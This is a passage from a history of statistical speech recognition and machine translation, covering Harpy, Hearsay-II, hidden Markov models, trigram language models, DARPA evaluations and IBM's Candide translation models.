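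To recognise a sentence, Harpy divided the sound into short segments and compared each with stored templates of speech sounds, which came from recordings of the same speaker. It then extended each remaining route by every sound that the network allowed next, and updated the route's score according to how well that sound matched the segment. It discarded routes that scored well below the best one. The program repeated this for each segment and, at the end of the sentence, output the words along the best remaining route.

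This method is called beam search, after the narrow beam of good routes it keeps. Suppose the network allows sentences beginning "tell me", "till noon" and "show me", and the user says "tell me". After the first word, "tell" and "till" have nearly equal scores, while "show" is far behind. Harpy drops "show" and everything that could have followed it, but keeps the other two. After the next word it can pick "tell", because "me" sounds little like "noon". It never has to choose between "tell" and "till" by the vowel alone, or go back and undo a choice.

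Dragon had searched every possible route through the network. This guaranteed that it would find the best match, but its computing time grew in proportion to the network's size. Harpy kept only the routes within its beam, so it lost that guarantee. If a speaker mumbled the first word badly enough, Harpy could drop the correct route and would not recover it, however clear the later words were. A wider beam reduces this risk but takes more computing.

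### Hearsay-II and its cooperating programs

Carnegie Mellon's other system kept its knowledge in separate programs. In *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues call these programs knowledge sources. One sorted stretches of sound into phonetic classes, another proposed words, and others parsed phrases or predicted words that the system had missed.

The programs communicated through a shared database called the blackboard. Each entry contained a hypothesis, such as that the word "tell" occupied a certain fraction of a second, and a credibility rating. A new hypothesis could trigger any program that could build on it. If the word program couldn't distinguish "tell" from "till", or later in the sentence "rings" from "brings", it could post all four words. A program that applied the rules of grammar could then favour the combinations that made acceptable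 phrases. The system worked on the most promising hypotheses first instead of going from left to right.

Hearsay-II's designers wanted it to cope with sentences that didn't fit a fixed grammar. They also wanted to be able to add a knowledge source, or remove one to see how much it contributed. A compiled network like Harpy's made both difficult. Hearsay-II was much closer to Pierce's picture of a listener who combines several kinds of knowledge, but it ran 2 to 20 times more slowly than Harpy and made more errors.

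### The results of 1976

Carnegie Mellon demonstrated Harpy in a document-retrieval task on 8 September 1976. The table compares the targets with Reddy's figures for the system.

| | Target, 1971 | Harpy, 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Connected | Connected |
| Speakers | Many | Five, each of whom had supplied 20 to 30 training sentences |
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Semantic errors | Under 10% | 5% |
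| Computer instructions per second of speech | About 300 million | 28 million |

Harpy comfortably beat the accuracy target and needed only about a tenth of the computing that the planners had allowed, but its five speakers barely met the requirement for "many" speakers.

Reddy also gives a word error rate of 3 percent, so one could call Harpy 97 percent accurate, counting words, or 95 percent accurate, counting sentences. If each word in a six-word sentence had an independent 3 percent chance of being wrong, about 17 percent of such sentences would contain an error. Harpy misunderstood only 5 percent of sentences, probably because its errors tended to fall in the same sentences and because some wrong words didn't affect the meaning.

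Both figures are for speakers whose voices Harpy had learned. Unfamiliar voices were still a serious problem, as they had been in 1952. In a separate test on strings of digits, Harpy got 2 percent of the words wrong. The error rate rose to 7 percent when it used general templates for twenty speakers, ten of them new to the system, and to as much as 11 percent over the telephone.

The document task may also have been easier than its vocabulary of 1,011 words suggests. Harpy's grammar allowed an average of 33 different words at each point in a sentence. Jelinek (2009), who led IBM's rival group, calls this kind of average a "false measure" of difficulty in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*. His group instead used perplexity, the number of equally likely words that would be as hard to choose between as the possible next words. It equals 2 raised to the power H, where H is the uncertainty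 about the next word in bits. Jelinek put the perplexity of the ARPA task at 2.

Both numbers can be right. A grammar might allow only one word in each of nine positions of a ten-word sentence, and 321 equally likely words in the tenth. The average number of choices is then (9 + 321)/10 = 33, but the perplexity is the tenth root of 321, or about 1.8.

Jelinek may have been remembering a different test when he gave his figure, because his sample sentences are about naval ships and Reddy describes a document retrieval task. But Harpy certainly relied on a grammar that ruled out most of what a person might say, so its success had no bearing on Pierce's claim about a general phonetic typewriter.

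It was evidence against his doubts about limited systems, but not against his economic argument, since processing one sentence cost about $5. Reddy also acknowledged that Harpy's network took a lot of memory and would not extend easily to vocabularies of more than 10,000 words, which was about the size Roberts had originally wanted. Reddy didn't think this limit was insurmountable.

The published results for Hearsay-II conflict. Erman and colleagues report correct interpretations of 90 percent of test sentences. Reddy, one of those colleagues, had earlier reported a semantic error rate of 16 percent with Harpy's grammar and 26 percent with a more complex one, using about 100 sentences from the training data. The newer account may describe a later test or an easier grammar. Hearsay-II just missed the target by Erman's figure and fell clearly short of it by Reddy's.

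The systems from BBN and the System Development Corporation also missed the accuracy target. Lea, who reviewed the programme for ARPA and the armed services, attributed this to their more ambitious goals. Their builders had tried to handle a sizeable part of spoken English, and had not tested and restricted the systems enough to reach 90 percent. Pierce had complained in 1969 that such work yielded no clear knowledge. The ARPA programme, which ran for five years and cost $15 million, had numerical targets and produced a system that met them, but nobody could rank its systems. Lea pointed out that the groups had used different tasks, and that there was no good way to decide whether 50 percent on a hard task was better than 95 percent on an easy one.

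### How the programme ended

ARPA did not fund the second five years. A common explanation is that the programme had failed, and the National Academies give this some support. The details of the final tests had not been settled at the start, an argument broke out over how the groups had conducted them, and some researchers and ARPA managers concluded that the programme had missed its objectives.

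Others close to the work judged it a success. Reddy called it one of the few five-year predictions in AI to come true on time and within budget, and Lea wrote that Harpy had "substantially met" the goals. Neither was neutral, since Reddy had helped build Harpy and Lea had worked for one of the contractors. Jelinek, a competitor with no reason to flatter the project, recalled that it "was declared a success", though he evidently thought the goals were too easy.

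The timing is also evidence against the common account. In November 1975, ten months before the Harpy demonstration, ARPA's programme manager, Major David Carlstrom, told the workshop that the programme would end in another year. According to the minutes by Science Applications, Inc., he wanted to keep the technology moving but expected that ARPA would find it hard to go on spending at the same level. The results of 1976 therefore can't explain why the original programme stopped, because it ran for its planned five years. The dispute over the tests may have helped to stop the follow-on, but money was short before anyone had seen the results.

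Support for the field as a whole continued after the programme ended. In NASA's *Voice Technology for Interactive Real-Time Command/Control Systems Application* (1977), the proceedings of a symposium, the naval officer Mike Curran reported that government and industry funding had increased overall. More than a dozen government agencies were supporting work on voice systems, and a growing number of companies were making recognisers for particular markets. Curran was one of the organisers and gave no totals, so his optimism warrants some caution. He also acknowledged an apparent shift from basic research to product development.

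ARPA returned to speech recognition on a large scale in 1984. According to the National Academies, the argument over the earlier tests led its managers and researchers to agree on detailed evaluation methods for the new programme.

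## How statistical methods made speech recognition work

IBM took up speech recognition in 1972 partly out of fear for its future sales. Jelinek recalls that people at the company worried computers would soon be fast enough for everything people wanted to do with them, until someone pointed out that recognising speech would take a great deal of computing. Jelinek, then an information theorist at Cornell University, phoned a former colleague at IBM to ask for a summer job. By the end of the summer he was running the speech group, in which only four people knew anything about speech.

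Information theory is the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable lines, and the group treated speech as a message of this kind. A speaker has a string of words W in mind. The speaker's mouth, the room and the microphone turn W into a sound A, with a lot of random variation. The recogniser receives only A and has to find the W that most probably produced it. Engineers call this a noisy-channel problem.

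In symbols, the recogniser should choose the W with the highest P(W|A), the probability of the words given the sound. Nobody can estimate this directly, because hardly any stretch of sound ever occurs twice. But Bayes' rule, a standard theorem of probability, splits it up:

P(W|A) = P(A|W) × P(W) / P(A)

P(A) is the same for every candidate, so the recogniser can ignore it and choose the W with the highest P(A|W) × P(W). The part of the system that the IBM group called the acoustic model estimates P(A|W), the probability that someone saying these words would make this sound. The language model estimates P(W), the probability that someone would say these words at all. Engineers can build the two models separately. The acoustic model needs recordings, but the language model needs only text, which is much cheaper.

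James and Janet Baker arrived at much the same approach with Dragon, their system at Carnegie Mellon. According to the National Academies, they became interested in speech as graduate students in 1970, when they saw its waveforms on an oscilloscope and thought of them as a pattern recognition problem. The Bakers relied on the probability that one word would follow another, while most other groups gave their programs rules of English and facts about what the speaker might be trying to convey.

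Jelinek calls Dragon clearly the best of the recognisers in ARPA's programme. Harpy did better in Reddy's figures, though these don't all come from the same tasks. But later systems, like Dragon, took their probabilities from data rather than handwritten rules.

### Hidden Markov models

Both groups estimated P(A|W) with hidden Markov models. In an ordinary Markov chain, a system moves from state to state, and the probability of each move depends only on the current state. In a hidden Markov model, each state also produces one of several possible outputs at random, so someone who sees only the outputs can't be sure which states they came from. The model is defined by its transition probabilities, which give the chance of moving from one state to another or staying put, and its emission probabilities, which give the chance of each output in each state.

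*State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition* (Makhoul and Schwartz, 1994) describes a typical model of a single speech sound, such as the vowel in "grey". Every hundredth of a second, the computer measures the frequencies in a short window of the recording and finds the most similar of 256 stored patterns, so a second of speech becomes a string of 100 pattern numbers. The model has three states, roughly for the beginning, middle and end of the vowel. Each state has its own emission probabilities, which are the chances that it produces each of the 256 patterns.

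The transitions allow for differences in speaking speed. If the middle state has a probability of 0.8 of staying where it is, the middle of the vowel lasts five steps on average, or a twentieth of a second. A slow speaker can stretch it, though the model gives the longer vowel a modestly lower probability. The program models a word by joining the models of its sounds in the order a pronouncing dictionary gives, and it models a sentence by joining the models of its words.

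The probability of any one route through the states is the product of the transition and emission probabilities along it. With three states, half a second of speech, or 50 steps, allows up to 3⁵⁰ routes (about 7 × 10²³), too many to check one by one. The Viterbi algorithm avoids this by keeping only the most probable route into each state at each step. A less probable route into the same state can't become the better one later, because what happens next depends only on the current state. With at most three ways into each of three states, 50 steps take about 450 calculations. Later systems usually added Harpy's beam search.

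The algorithm finds the single most probable route. The probability of a string of words is the sum of the probabilities of all its routes, so the most probable route doesn't always belong to the most probable string. Jelinek's group used the algorithm despite knowing this.

The program estimates the probabilities from recordings, a transcript of each and a pronouncing dictionary. No one has to mark where each sound begins. The program starts with rough guesses and uses them to calculate, for every hundredth of a second, how likely the speaker was to have been in each state, given the known words. It then adds up these likelihoods as fractional counts. Suppose the middle state of the vowel accounts for 200 steps in total, and pattern 17 was present for 30 of them. The new emission probability of pattern 17 in that state is 30/200, or 0.15. The program re-estimates the transition probabilities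 in the same way, then repeats the whole process with the new numbers. Each round makes the recordings at least as probable under the model as before, and about five rounds are usually enough. The result is a set of probabilities that small changes can't improve, though it may not be the best possible set.

The mathematician Leonard Baum and his colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US defence research centre, had worked out this method in the late 1960s. One of their main papers appeared in 1967, two years before Pierce's letter. Pierce understandably overlooked it, since researchers first applied these models to speech in the 1970s. Even in the early 1980s only a handful of organisations used them. AT&T and BBN began using them after the institute held a workshop in 1980.

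### Context as counts

IBM's first experiments did not have to estimate P(W), because the group wrote an artificial grammar and knew the exact probability of each sentence it generated, such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol". In about 1978 the group switched to real sentences from IBM's internal correspondence, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Stan Petrick, a linguist on loan to the group, had promised to "just make a little grammar" for natural English, but never did. John Cocke, a computer designer at IBM, suggested predicting each word from the two before it.

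This is a trigram model, the three-word case of an n-gram model. To estimate the probability of "pen" after "a fountain", the program counts how often "a fountain pen" occurs in a large collection of text and divides by the number of times "a fountain" occurs.

Suppose someone whose accent makes "pen" sound rather like "pin" dictates a letter. In the acoustic model, the sound is three times as probable if the word was "pin" as if it was "pen". The table shows what happens when the word follows each of two pairs of words, using invented but plausible probabilities.

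| Candidate | Acoustic model | Language model | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| a fountain **pin** | 0.006 | 0.0001 | 0.0000006 |
| a fountain **pen** | 0.002 | 0.25 | 0.0005 |
| dropped the **pin** | 0.006 | 0.0005 | 0.000003 |
| dropped the **pen** | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.000002 |

The program would type "pin" both times if it used only the sound. With the language model, it types "a fountain pen", which it calculates to be more than 800 times as probable as "a fountain pin". After "dropped the", both words are reasonable and the language model gives one only a slightly higher probability, so the program chooses based on the sound.

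Raw counts are not enough. A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 125 billion different trigrams, and most of the perfectly good ones will never occur in any collection of text. If "a fountain pin" has a count of zero, its probability is zero, and the program could not type it however clearly someone said it. Jelinek's group therefore mixed three estimates:

P(w₃|w₁,w₂) = λ₃ f(w₃|w₁,w₂) + λ₂ f(w₃|w₂) + λ₁ f(w₃)

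Here f is the word's relative frequency in the text after the previous two words, after the previous word, and on its own. The weights λ add up to 1. A trigram that never occurs in the text still gets a small probability from the other two terms, a technique called smoothing.

Pierce had thought that a machine would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of English. The trigram model has neither, and uses only counts of three-word sequences in text written by people who have both. Transcription also requires less understanding than translation. A program can transcribe Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box in the pen without determining whether "pen" means a writing pen or a playpen.

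A trigram model misses a lot. In "the pen he had borrowed from his sister leaked", "pen" makes "leaked" likely but is too far back to help. Jelinek's group was sure that grammar would do better. It tried using the parts of speech of the preceding words, which didn't help, and in 1987 it paid the University of Lancaster to mark the grammatical structure of many English sentences. Yet n-grams were still the usual language model decades later, according to *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014).

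Linguists and AI researchers objected strongly to statistical methods. In 1969 the linguist Noam Chomsky wrote that the "probability of a sentence" was an "entirely useless" notion (quoted in Ney, *Statistical Approach to ASR and NLP*, 2012). He had argued in 1957 that neither "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" nor the same words in reverse order had ever occurred, so any statistical model would rule out both equally, although only the first is grammatical. A model based on raw counts would do this, but a smoothed model can give two new sentences different probabilities, because the word pairs in one may be more common than those in the other. Liberman notes that later work refuted Chomsky's argument as a general case against statistical models.

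According to Ney, most experts in AI and language processing nevertheless accepted Chomsky's verdict on sentence probabilities. Kenneth Church, who later became a leading advocate of statistical methods, told Liberman in the late 1970s that one of his professors at MIT used to say, "If you need to count higher than one, you've made a mistake."

Huang and his co-authors give the linguists a good answer. A Markov model can be used as an approximation even though no natural language is a Markov process. If a fact about the earlier words matters, the designer can add states that record it.

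IBM's recogniser, Tangora, was named after a typist who had reached 147 words a minute at a New York business show in 1923. By 1984 it worked in real time with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. *Acoustic Markov Models Used in the Tangora Speech Recognition System* (Bahl, Brown and colleagues, 1988) reported a vocabulary of 20,000 words and about 20 minutes of training for each new user. Users still had to pause between words.

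The Bakers had joined IBM in 1975 and built a program that recognized continuous speech with a 1,000-word vocabulary, but it took about an hour to decode one sentence. They left in 1979, impatient for simpler products, and founded Dragon Systems in 1982. Its general dictation program of 1990 also required pauses between words. In 1997 the company released Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which recognized continuous speech with a 23,000-word vocabulary on an ordinary personal computer. IBM released a rival within weeks, and together the two companies sold more than 75,000 copies that year. Huang and his co-authors, including James Baker, attribute Dragon's success to simplified methods that gave good value on the desktop computers of the day, not to unusually low error rates.

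### Shared data and scored tests

DARPA, as ARPA was by then called, had returned to speech recognition in 1984, and Charles Wayne started a new programme there two years later. IBM's group had always compared its methods on a fixed set of recordings, and Wayne turned this practice into a contest between laboratories. Every group received the same training material. The National Bureau of Standards, a neutral body, then tested the systems on new recordings and scored them by word error rate. A system that gets one word wrong and adds one extra in a ten-word sentence has an error rate of 20 percent.

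The first large collection, Resource Management, consisted of questions about naval ships that people read aloud, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. The sentences that Jelinek remembered as ARPA's task in the 1970s evidently come from this collection. His perplexity figure of 2 doesn't fit it either, since published tests on it had perplexities of 60 or more.

The laboratories competed in official tests every six to nine months and explained their methods to each other after each round. Many researchers complained that this was like going back to kindergarten, and engineers who shared Pierce's outlook objected that no amount of measurement would turn water into gasoline. But researchers who had resented two tests a year were soon testing their own systems every hour, and some groups took part without any funding.

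*Language resources, intelligence, and community*, the slides from a 2018 talk, sets out Liberman's view that the design addressed the criticisms in Pierce's letter almost point by point. An outside body now measured results on shared data, which answered Pierce's charge of "glamour and deceit". Pierce had also complained that the work yielded no clear knowledge, and participants now had to reveal how their systems worked when they reported their scores. The scores also gave DARPA evidence of gradual progress to justify further funding when the technology had no great commercial success.

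*A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) goes further and claims that no other sort of programme could have been funded in America at the time. That is hard to test. DARPA was already funding speech research again before Wayne's programme began, so the tests may better explain why the funding continued than why it resumed. Church and Liberman also built their careers in the field that Wayne's programme supported. But their main point is convincing, because by 1990 anyone could rank ARPA's systems, which nobody could do in 1976.

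The National Academies describe a concern that the tests narrowed the range of approaches, because every laboratory quickly adopted whatever had won the last round. The tests also couldn't measure whether a better score would make anyone's work easier, which had been Pierce's economic objection.

### From reading aloud to conversation

Makhoul and Schwartz reported that word error rates in the programme fell by a factor of five in five years. Several improvements contributed. Neighbouring sounds change each other, so the "ey" in "grey" differs from the one in "whales". Giving each sound a separate model for each pair of neighbours roughly halved the error rate, as did adding a measure of how fast the frequencies were changing. Allowing for the way words run together cut errors by about 20 percent, and better estimates of the probabilities cut them by about another 20 percent. If these gains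 multiplied, they would reduce errors about sixfold.

More recordings also helped at first. On the naval sentences, four times as much training data halved the error rate. The extra data was unusually valuable there because the test sentences followed the same patterns as the training sentences. On sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, doubling the data made no significant difference.

Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, compared the best published machine results with people's performance on the same or similar material. The best recogniser got 0.72 percent of digit strings wrong, 80 times the human rate of 0.009 percent. On letters of the alphabet, the machine error rate was 5 percent and the human rate 1.6 percent, although the people had the harder task of recognising letters run together. For sentences read aloud in quiet conditions, machines often made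 more than ten times as many errors as people.

The comparison isn't quite even. Lippmann took the best recogniser for each task, and a recogniser tuned for one task usually did worse on the others. The human listeners in the digit test earned bonuses for accuracy and could replay the recordings.

Telephone conversation was much harder to recognise. The Switchboard collection contains calls between people who were asked to discuss a set topic, such as credit cards, and who said things like "I uh, I try to get maybe just one or two". The best recognisers of the mid-1990s got about 43 percent of the words wrong, while people got about 4 percent wrong.

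Official tests moved from read sentences to news broadcasts and then to conversation, including calls on mobile phones. By the mid-2000s the best systems still got about 15 to 20 percent of words wrong in telephone conversations. That error rate had fallen by a factor of two to three in about ten years, much more slowly than the rate for read speech. It fell little further until neural networks replaced part of the acoustic model after 2010.

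A shortage of suitable text probably explains some of the difficulty. Developers could train a language model for business news on more than 300 million words. For casual conversation, someone has to transcribe recordings, and the 240 hours of Switchboard calls come to only about three million words.

### The dispute over small improvements

The fivefold drop in errors persuaded many researchers that they only had to keep improving the same methods. At a National Academy of Sciences colloquium in 1993, Stephen Levinson, who had helped to introduce hidden Markov models at AT&T, asked Makhoul and Jelinek how their best laboratory systems compared with people. In *Speech Recognition Technology* (1994), he reports that the majority thought error rates were only about ten times too high and expected the systems that eventually matched people to look much like the existing ones. At the pace of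 the previous five years, a tenfold improvement would have taken about seven more years.

Levinson disagreed. He compared the field to astronomy before Newton, when astronomers could improve their predictions by adding circles to the planets' paths without learning what moved the planets. Speech exists to convey meaning, he argued, and a machine that extracted the meaning would get the words as a by-product. He repeated the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's warning that climbing a tree looks like progress towards the moon until one reaches the top. He expected slow progress and small markets in the near term, but thought machines would match people within 40 to 50 years, after a scientific revolution.

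Levinson was closer to the truth about the pace of progress. Seven years later, recognisers were nowhere near human performance in conversation. But the evidence for his remedy is weak. Lippmann cites experiments in which trained listeners heard nonsense syllables in a quiet room and got only about 2 percent wrong. Neither meaning nor grammar could have helped them. People use context on a noisy train, as Pierce had observed, but they also hear individual sounds far more accurately than the machines of the 1990s did. Lippmann therefore recommended work on the acoustic side, especially on noise and casual speech.

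In 1996 Hervé Bourlard, Hynek Hermansky and Nelson Morgan worried that speech recognition researchers would discard good ideas too early if they judged every idea by its error rate. Laboratories had tuned the standard method for so long that almost any new one would do worse at first. Jelinek replied in the same journal, and *very sad news* (2010), a tribute to him, recommends the reply for its account of his famous remark about firing linguists. In 2010 Liberman thought that many small improvements had made speech recognition "quite workable in many applications" without any major breakthrough. Bourlard and Morgan had spent years on a method that used a neural network to estimate the acoustic probabilities.

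## How statistical methods made machine translation useful

In the mid-1980s, some of IBM's speech researchers began to wonder what else they could use their methods for. Jelinek and Robert Mercer came up with two candidates, machine translation and the stock market. The group started on translation in 1987. They chose to translate from French into English because they could judge the English results and the two languages are fairly similar. None of them spoke French, so four of them took a two-week course.

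Data was also available for French, because the Canadian parliament publishes its proceedings, called Hansard, in both English and French. They form a large parallel corpus, a collection of texts paired with their translations. A program first had to match each sentence with its translation. It could do this by comparing their lengths rather than their words, because long sentences tend to have long translations. IBM's program counted words, and one from Bell Labs counted characters.

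To translate French into English, the group reused its speech recognition formula, with French text in place of sound. It treated each French sentence f as if the writer had an English sentence e in mind, and the program looked for the e with the highest P(e) × P(f|e). The language model that supplied P(e) was much the same as in speech recognition, but the group needed a new model for P(f|e), the probability that a translator given e would produce f.

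Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues explained in *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation* (1993) that the translation model in a French-to-English program can be sloppy if it models translation in the other direction, from English into French. Their simplest models give "Je n'ai pas de stylo" and the scrambled "Je pas ai ne de stylo" essentially the same probability as translations of "I do not have a pen". This does no harm, since nobody will ask the program to translate the scrambled version. The English output does have to be grammatical, but the language model takes care of that.

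### Word translations from counts

The IBM group built five translation models, of which Model 1 is the simplest. All five use alignments, which match each French word to the English word it came from. For "And the program has been implemented" and "Le programme a été mis en application", the most likely alignment connects *le* to "the" and all three words of *mis en application* to "implemented", and leaves "and" unconnected. French words with no English source, such as the *à* in "J'applaudis à la décision" ("I applaud the decision"), connect to an imaginary null word.

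Suppose the English sentence has l words and the French sentence has m. Each French word could come from any of the English words or from the null word, so there are (l + 1)ᵐ possible alignments. Model 1 treats them all as equally likely at the outset. The probability of the French sentence together with one particular alignment a is

P(f, a|e) = ε/(l + 1)ᵐ × t(f₁|g₁) × t(f₂|g₂) × … × t(fₘ|gₘ)

Here gⱼ is the English word that the alignment connects to the French word fⱼ, and t(fⱼ|gⱼ) is the probability that gⱼ translates as fⱼ. The small constant ε stands for the probability of the French sentence's length.

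To get P(f|e), the program has to add this up over all the alignments, and two ten-word sentences have about 26 billion of them. Fortunately, the sum can be rearranged:

P(f|e) = ε/(l + 1)ᵐ × S₁ × S₂ × … × Sₘ, where Sⱼ = t(fⱼ|e₀) + t(fⱼ|e₁) + … + t(fⱼ|eₗ)

The null word is e₀. For the ten-word sentences, this takes only 110 translation probabilities. The group hadn't yet found the shortcut when they published their preliminary results in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1990), and they had to limit themselves to 9,000 words in each language.

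At the start, the program doesn't know the translation probabilities. Anyone who had the alignments could estimate them by counting, and anyone who had the probabilities could work out the likely alignments, but the program has neither. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which had also trained the group's hidden Markov models, starts by making all the probabilities equal and then repeats two steps:

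1. For each French word in a sentence pair, share out one count among the English words in that pair, in proportion to their current probabilities of producing it.
2. For each English word, add up its counts for each French word and divide by its total count. The results are the new probabilities.

This example ignores the null word and uses a corpus of only three pairs: "the door" and *la porte*, "the pen" and *la plume*, and "a pen" and *une plume*. The corpus has four different French words, so every probability starts at 0.25.

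| English word | French word | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | la | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| the | porte | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| the | plume | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| door | porte | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| door | la | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| pen | plume | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| pen | la | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| pen | une | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| a | une | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
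| a | plume | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

In round 1 the program splits one count for each French word equally between the two English words paired with it. "The" gets half a count for *la* from each of two pairs, plus half a count each for *porte* and *plume*, so *la* has one of its two counts, or 0.50. "Door" occurs only once, so *la* and *porte* are still equally likely translations.

In round 2 the program can start to match "door" with *porte*. The probability of *porte* is 0.25 from "the" and 0.50 from "door", so "door" gets two thirds of its count. The *la* in the same pair still divides evenly. "Door" therefore has counts of 2/3 for *porte* and 1/2 for *la*, and dividing each by their total gives probabilities of 0.57 and 0.43. Further rounds push the four correct translations towards 1. The program matches "door" with *porte* largely because "the" is a better explanation for *la*.

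The group's first method, from 1988, was roughly equivalent to a single round of EM. It counted "La porte est rouge" ("The door is red") as some evidence that "red" means *porte*, no matter how many other sentences had shown that it means *rouge*. With more rounds, that count shrinks toward zero.

For the 1993 paper, the group trained its program on 1,778,620 sentence pairs. Each of 42,005 English words started with an equal probability of translating as any of 58,016 French words. After twelve rounds of training, which started with Model 1 and moved on to the later models, each English word had an average of about 39 candidates left. For "the", the program gave *le* a probability of 0.50, *la* 0.21, *les* 0.16 and *l'* 0.09. Its only built-in knowledge of either language was a set of rules for finding the boundaries of words and sentences. Training took just under 100 megabytes of memory,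 roughly 10,000 times the fast memory of the computer in the 1954 demonstration.

### What the later IBM models added

Model 1 ignores word order. Model 2 makes a connection more or less likely depending on where the two words are in their sentences. This usually helps, but in one case it caused an error. The corpus pairs "Il me semble faire signe que oui" with "It seems to me that he is nodding". Model 1 correctly connected "il" to "he", but Model 2 connected it to "it" because "he" was too far away. The later models made the same mistake.

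Model 3 adds fertility, the number of French words that an English word produces. "Not" usually produces two, *ne* and *pas*. "Farmers" also usually produces two, because French tends to add an article. But Model 3 places each French word separately, so if a long phrase moves to another part of the sentence, the model penalises every word in it. Model 4 places words relative to those it has already placed. Each word belongs to one of 50 automatically formed classes, which also affect the placement. After training, Model 4 gave *développement* a probability of 0.80 of going just before the French for "government's" and 0.02 of going just after it.

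Models 3 and 4 waste much of their probability on impossible sentences, with two words in one position and none in another. Model 5 corrects this but is so cumbersome that the program must first use the simpler models to find a few promising alignments for it. The shortcut for adding up all the alignments works only for Models 1 and 2.

All five models still had faults. Each French word could come from only one English word, so the program connected *donnerai* to "give" but not to "will". It also treated every form of a verb as a separate word. Of the 39 forms of *parler*, "to speak", 28 occurred in the training text, and the program could not connect the other eleven with speaking. None of the models took neighbouring English words into account. *The Candide System for Machine Translation* (Berger, Brown and colleagues, 1994) points out that "run" needs different translations in "run the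 program" and "run the race".

### The review of 1988

The group submitted its first results to Coling 1988, an international conference on computational linguistics. An anonymous reviewer replied that by 1950 everyone had recognised the statistical approach as mistaken. The reviewer added that "the crude force of computers is not science" and that the paper was beyond the conference's scope.

The quotation is almost certainly genuine, though both published versions come from members of the IBM group. Jelinek printed part of the review, dated 1 March 1988. Way's *A critique of Statistical Machine Translation* has a nearly identical text, which Way got from Peter Brown, the first author of the reviewed paper, who still had it on his office wall. Jelinek calls it a "rejection review", which is misleading because Coling accepted the paper anyway. Way congratulates the organisers on their open-mindedness.

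The reviewer was also wrong about the history. Weaver suggested statistical methods only in 1949, and Hutchins (1995) writes that the first researchers tried them in the early 1950s. Brown and his co-authors acknowledge that these researchers soon gave up, so the reviewer was right that the field had once dropped the idea. But computers of that period were far too small to test it properly.

Brown's talk at a specialist translation conference the same year went no better. Pierre Isabelle, who was in the audience, told Way that people shook their heads and grunted in disbelief, and that hardly anyone understood the mathematics well enough to object to it. Isabelle also thought Brown had said that statistics was about to eradicate rule-based translation, the field in which nearly everyone else in the room made a living. Brown denied this. Walter Daelemans recalled that one group of researchers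 laughed the talk off as a rehash of word-by-word translation. Daelemans thought this was probably fair at the time, and Model 1 does look much like word-by-word translation.

### Candide against SYSTRAN

DARPA, which was called ARPA again for a few years from 1993, paid for the next stage and tested the results. It supported three very different research systems. One was IBM's Candide. Another, Pangloss, came from three American universities and used linguistic rules and stored knowledge to translate Spanish. The third, Dragon Systems' Lingstat, combined statistics and linguistics to translate Japanese. DARPA compared all three with commercial systems, including the rule-based SYSTRAN.

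In the tests of July 1992, professional translators put English newspaper articles into French, Spanish and Japanese, the machines translated them back, and readers answered questions about the result. This was supposed to make the three languages comparable, but the testers couldn't separate the machines' mistakes from the translators', which was a serious flaw. A panel of expert translators also graded the output, taking an average of 26 minutes per passage. White, O'Connell and Carlson (1993), in *Evaluation of Machine Translation*, found that people who knew only English could do a similar job in 15 minutes, and that their ratings distinguished the systems better.

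*Evaluation in the ARPA Machine Translation Program* (White and O'Connell, 1994) describes the improved tests of 1993. The French part had 22 articles, 14 about company mergers and 8 of general news. Eleven native English speakers rated the translations, and none of them saw two translations of the same article. For fluency, they rated how well formed each sentence was, from 1 to 5. For adequacy, they compared the machine's version with fragments of an expert translation, about 11 words long on average, and rated how much of each fragment's meaning it preserved, also from 1 to 5. For comprehension, they answered six multiple-choice questions per article. The testers divided the fluency and adequacy ratings by 5, so the lowest possible score for each was 0.2, not 0.

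| French to English, 1993 | Fluency | Adequacy | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYSTRAN | 0.540 | 0.743 | 0.813 |
| Candide | 0.580 | 0.670 | 0.729 |
| Candide with human help | 0.838 | 0.850 | 0.896 |
| Novice translators | 0.833 | 0.840 | not reported |

Candide's English was slightly more fluent than SYSTRAN's but conveyed less of the meaning, as one would expect from a good language model and a crude translation model. This combination is awkward for readers because mistakes in fluent text are hard to notice, as Bar-Hillel had warned in 1960. However, IBM had trained Candide mostly on parliamentary debates, and the texts it translated here were newspaper articles, many of them about mergers.

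Both systems did much worse than the human translators, who were novices, usually students. With Candide's draft and an on-screen dictionary, the novices took 37.5 percent less time than without them, and their translations were at least as good. This result looks much better than that of ALPAC's postediting trial, which found no average gain in speed. But DARPA's testers later abandoned this kind of measurement because it depended too much on the translators' skill and the quality of the editing software.

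A test in January 1994 compared Candide with more commercial systems on 20 new articles. *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994) reports that Candide scored 0.524 for fluency, 0.638 for adequacy and 0.781 for comprehension. The best French system, a commercial product called XLT, scored 0.554, 0.786 and 0.851. The ratings now ran from 0 to 1. On that scale, Candide's 1993 scores would have been about 0.48 for fluency and 0.59 for adequacy, so it had probably improved a little. SYSTRAN's comprehension score fell from 0.813 to 0.684, although White and his co-authors say the system had improved, so scores from different years and articles are evidently a poor guide to progress.

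IBM's own tests were easier. Berger and colleagues gave Candide 100 unseen Hansard sentences of up to 15 words, and it translated 45 correctly in 1992 and 62 in 1993. By then it was no longer purely statistical, because before translating it replaced names and numbers with markers, reduced verbs to their infinitives and rearranged the text to make the two languages more alike. During training, for example, "my aunt's pen" became something closer to "the pen of my aunt".

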